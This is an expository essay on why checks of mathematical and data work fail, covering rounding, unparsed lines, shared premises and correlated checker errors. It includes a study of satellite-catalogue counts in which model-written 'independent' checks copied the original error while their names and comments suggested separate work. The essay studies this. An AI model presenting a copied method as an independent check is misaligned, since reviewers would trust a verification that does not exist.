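The size above which a number can be off by 1 and still pass depends only on the tolerance. With the 0.002 percent that Shalyt and colleagues allow when they compare formulas numerically, that size would be 50,000. Comparing whole numbers exactly, and allowing a tolerance only where a solution rounds, avoids this problem. In Ray's checkers for simple arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer left 28 false acceptances, and a strict numerical comparison removed them.

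Rounding can also produce an error that no single line contains. A solution may write 2/7 = 0.286, which is correct to three decimals, and then 7,000 × 0.286 = 2,002, which is exact. But 7,000 × 2/7 is 2,000. A critic that recomputes each line from the numbers in it will accept both lines. To find the error, it has to carry the exact fraction through both lines.

### Steps that the checker never tests

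A solver might write, "Twice 3.5 less 5 leaves 3, so the shorter side is 3 m." The shorter side is 2 m, and using 3 m would give a perimeter of 19 m instead of 17 m. The program that Elimelech and colleagues built would miss this error because it tests only equations and the sentence contains none.

A checker may also fail to read a formula. In Xin's audit, the checker with the tolerance gave no verdict on 12.7 percent of the answers it should have handled, including every answer written as a set and every unreduced fraction. All its verdicts on the rest were right. If a developer counted missing verdicts as acceptances, those answers would look verified.

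Counting inputs as rejections when a checker cannot parse them can make it look more accurate than it is. Ray tested an open-source validator for structured data on 80 faulty inputs. It accepted none of them, but it had been unable to parse any of the 80 and would have failed on correct inputs in the same format too. Xin therefore recommends reporting coverage, the share of cases on which a checker reaches a verdict, alongside accuracy. For a written solution, the equivalent is to list the lines that the software did not evaluate, so that a model or a person can work through them.

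A developer can also change how the solver writes. Elimelech and colleagues suggest training models to state their intermediate claims in a form that software can check, even when the final answer does not need them. They compare this to chip design, where engineers add circuits solely to make a chip easier to test.

### Faults in the checking program

In Padhi's project, a solver reported that no solution existed, no matter how large a family of formulas it searched. The cause was that the program did a division in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results, instead of using exact fractions.

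Rounding can make a solution disappear. For example, the equations a/3 + b = 0 and a + 3b = 0 have the solution a = 3, b = −1 and all its multiples. If a program stores 1/3 as 0.333, the first equation becomes 0.333a + b = 0. Substituting a = −3b from the second equation gives 0.001b = 0, so the only solution left is the trivial one, a = 0, b = 0. The program correctly solved the rounded equations, and its output looks like proof that no nonzero solution exists.

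Padhi tried every new tool on a problem with a known answer before using it on an open one. This showed that one routine in a computer algebra library failed on the examples in the library's own documentation. Padhi also made the solver report how many candidate formulas it had found before it compared them with the data. A count of zero meant the search was too narrow, and if there were candidates but all of them failed, the problem was set up wrongly. Before adding this count, Padhi had spent a lot of effort widening searches that could never have succeeded.

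Checking only easy cases can miss an error. Another of Padhi's programs used a wrong limit that corrupted a sequence beyond about the 104th term but left the earlier terms correct. Padhi found the fault only by testing a formula against the whole sequence. This is one researcher's account of one project, but Padhi found every error it lists by comparison with an independently known quantity, and none by reading the code or the proof.

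A critic that writes its own checking code can easily apply the same test. Before relying on a program that compares expansions, the critic can run it on (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1, which should pass, and on (x + 1)² = x² + 1, which should fail. If the program returns the same result for both, it is not a usable check.

### Two counts built on one premise

Suppose a critic takes 13 to be the sum of the two sides and passes the equation 3x − 2 = 13 to two programs. One rearranges the equation, the other narrows down the root numerically, and both find x = 5, so the critic confirms an answer of 8 m. Although the programs share no code, they solve the same equation, so their agreement doesn't show that the equation is right. Only a test against the original problem would expose the error, using the resulting sides of 8 m and 5 m and area of 40 square metres.

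The same thing happened in a much larger calculation. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, compared two public catalogues of satellites and space debris, CelesTrak's satellite catalogue and the General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects (GCAT). The program counted seven kinds of discrepancy, such as objects that one catalogue lists as still in orbit and the other does not. No answer key existed, so it computed each count twice, once with Python on the original files and once with SPARQL, a database query language, on a graph of 2.3 million facts that a separate script had built from those files. If the two results for any count had differed, the program would have stopped with an error.

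All seven pairs agreed, and Rovai published the numbers. Three of them were wrong.

| Count | Both methods | First correction | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects that one catalogue lists as in orbit and the other as gone | 932 | 261 | 220 |
| Objects missing from one catalogue | 900 | 622 | 622 |
| Lost objects that CelesTrak does not mark as lost | 1,104 | 1,094 | 1,094 |

The largest error came from a misunderstanding of GCAT's status codes. Each GCAT record covers one phase of an object's flight, and the code names the event that ended the phase. The program had a list of codes that meant an object was gone, and it treated every other code as "still in orbit". For example, Gemini 8 docked with another vehicle and later landed. GCAT's record ends at the docking, while CelesTrak gives the landing, so the program counted a disagreement even though both are right. Of the 932 supposed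 disagreements, 500 involved a docking or a similar attachment.

The Python count and the script that built the graph both imported the same list of codes, so no object could have made them disagree about what a code meant. By contrast, the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment could interpret their shared specification differently. A third check returned 3,564 findings, exactly the sum of six of the seven counts, but it selected the same items from the same graph, so the total had to match whether the counts were right or wrong.

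The other two errors came from data the program did not use. It never downloaded one of GCAT's four main files, so it counted 278 objects in that file as missing. It also overlooked a CelesTrak field that marks lost objects, and ten of the 1,104 were marked as lost.

Rovai found the errors by going back to the sources and reading what the codes meant. The first correction was still wrong because it treated objects that had exploded or collided as destroyed. GCAT's definitions allow an object to survive a collision, and the program didn't read the file that lists later phases of an object's history. For example, the satellites Cosmos 2251 and Iridium 33 collided in 2009, and GCAT lists both as still in orbit in a later phase. Using the full histories removed 42 objects and added one, which gave 220. A separate GCAT file gives 219, and Rovai does not rule out another revision.

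After finding the first error, Rovai wrote an automatic check that requires every status code to have a category. It flagged nine codes in the original program. It found nothing in the first correction, because the codes for explosions and collisions now had a category, though the wrong one. A program can test whether a definition is complete, but someone has to compare the definition with the source to test whether it is right.

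### Asking a model for an independent check

Rovai then tested whether language models would write a more independent check if asked. Three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) received the original faulty code and had to write a second way to count the disputed objects. Of the five prompts, the first asked for a second method, the second asked for an independent one, and the third also forbade sharing code with the original. The last two repeated the second and third prompts and added GCAT's definitions of the status codes. Each model answered each prompt five times, for a total of 75 attempts.

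Of the 75 programs, 72 returned the wrong count of 932. Supplying the definitions made no difference, since 29 of the 30 programs written with them also returned 932.

To see what the programs were counting, Rovai ran them on an invented catalogue with 14 kinds of object. It contained one object of the first kind, two of the second, four of the third and so on, doubling each time, so any total shows which kinds a program counted. A total of 5, for example, can only be 1 + 4, the first and third kinds. All but three programs counted exactly the same kinds as the faulty code they had been shown. One of the three read a different CelesTrak field, which the invented catalogue left blank, but it still returned 932 on the real data.

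Of the three programs that did not return 932, one Sonnet program returned 0 because it could not read the file properly, and two Opus programs stopped without giving a count when they reached codes they had not classified. One of these two listed the codes that caused the original error, and it was the only one of the 75 programs that would have exposed it. Several of the other programs had new names and comments that cited the documentation, so a reviewer might have taken them for separate work. One Opus program had comments correctly stating that an exploded object continues as a debris fragment and that a collided one may survive, but it used the same comparison as the faulty code.

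The models had no tools and could not look up the file of later flight phases, so the experiment does not show what an agent with access to the sources would do. It also covers one task and models from one company. Rovai ran this experiment to replace a weaker one, in which the prompt paraphrased the faulty code so loosely that it no longer contained the error.

The experiment is another reason to hide the first solution from the second solver in a mathematical critic, although the second solver can still misread the problem the same way the first did.

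Checking against an outside value is better still, where one exists. Padhi had a chain of five reductions, each checked only against the one before, so an error in a shared assumption could have passed through all of them. A script of about twenty lines then compared the end result with seven exact values computed by other means, and all seven matched. A solver can often do a smaller version of this check by working out a special case by hand and comparing it with the general formula.

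### Correct answers that checkers reject

A check can also reject a correct result. The best measurements of this error come from answer checkers, which developers use to grade models and to reward them in training. A critic that compares its own result with the written one can make the same mistakes.

Xin measured these false alarms by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a full stop or a line break. Any rejection is then a mistake, so nobody has to judge the cases by hand. The four checkers accepted 53.8, 79.9, 87.3 and 95.2 percent of the rewritten answers that they were designed to handle. The two lowest scores came from two settings of the same library, math-verify, and those settings disagreed on half of the cases. In the default setting, 93 percent of the rejections came from spaces and punctuation. Real answers do not contain such changes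 at these rates, so the scores don't predict how often a checker rejects a model's work.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. When a checker accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99 percent of the time. But on average the checkers rejected 14 percent of the correct answers, rising to 22 percent on the hardest collection and more than 40 percent on general science questions. Rejections became more common as the models that wrote the answers became stronger. Huang and colleagues think this is because stronger models solve complex problems whose answers the rules cannot match.

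*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) had two language models rejudge 226,000 answers that a checker called Prime Verifier had rejected. Both models considered 87,000 of them correct, so more than a third of the rejections (38.5 percent) were wrong. This figure doesn't measure the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 themselves and disagreed with the models' judgment on only one. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in one of the two answers being compared, followed by formatting and notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other.

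The table shows pairs that are equal but that a rule-based checker can treat as different.

| One form | The other form | What a checker needs to accept the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 448/15625 | 0.028672 | Conversion of the decimal to an exact fraction |
| 0.5π | 90° | The knowledge that the answer is an angle |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | Conversion of units |
| 1/2 | 1/2 followed by a full stop | Removal of punctuation |

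*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared a rule-based checker with a language model as judge on 500 competition problems. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. The language model made more errors of both kinds, wrongly rejecting 81 answers and wrongly accepting 168.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and found that rule-based answer checkers mostly reject too much, while language models mostly accept too much. One exception was a model trained to score mathematics, which accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers and rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones. They conclude that what a checker tests and who built it matter more than whether it is rule-based or a language model.

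Faults in checking code also cause false alarms. One of Padhi's programs dropped the part of each fraction after the decimal point, so it rejected a correct formula with half-integer coefficients. The formula n²/2 + n/2 for the sum of the first n whole numbers gives 10 at n = 4, but 0 if a program turns both coefficients into 0.

Making a checker stricter can reduce what it can parse. Ray replaced math-verify with a stricter check built on SymPy, which eliminated false acceptances on the test cases but cut the number it could parse from 90 to 76 out of 100. Huang and colleagues got a better balance by keeping the rules and passing only the rejected answers to a language model. This raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points, and more than 98 percent of acceptances were still right. Similarly, a critic could have a model recheck any mismatch before reporting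 an error.

### When checkers repeat a mistake

Running a checker on several answers to the same problem does not average out its mistakes if it makes the same mistake each time. For example, if the reference answer is 1/2 and all eight attempts end in "0.5", a checker that compares text will reject all eight.

In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), Xin measured how often this happens in groups of eight answers that a small Qwen model gave to the same problem. Over 24,998 groups, the checker errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. If n verdicts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

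n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent verdicts. With no correlation this is n, and with perfect correlation it is 1. For eight answers and a correlation of 0.53, it is 8 / 4.71, or about 1.7. The errors were strongly correlated for answers with fractions, roots and symbolic expressions, and hardly at all for answers with units. Xin warns that part of the correlation may come from the problems, because some are harder than others, and does not separate the two causes.

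Adding different checkers helps less than one would expect from their number. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models from seven families and found that together they were worth about two independent votes. The panel was not meaningfully better than its best single member. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, so the figure may differ for mathematics.

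*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that more accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. In its main panel of ten judges, the average correlation between errors was 0.21, so the ten verdicts were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Among the strongest commercial models the correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, even when they came from different companies. Of the combinations tested, panels that mixed these models with open-weight ones were the most accurate and carried the most independent information.
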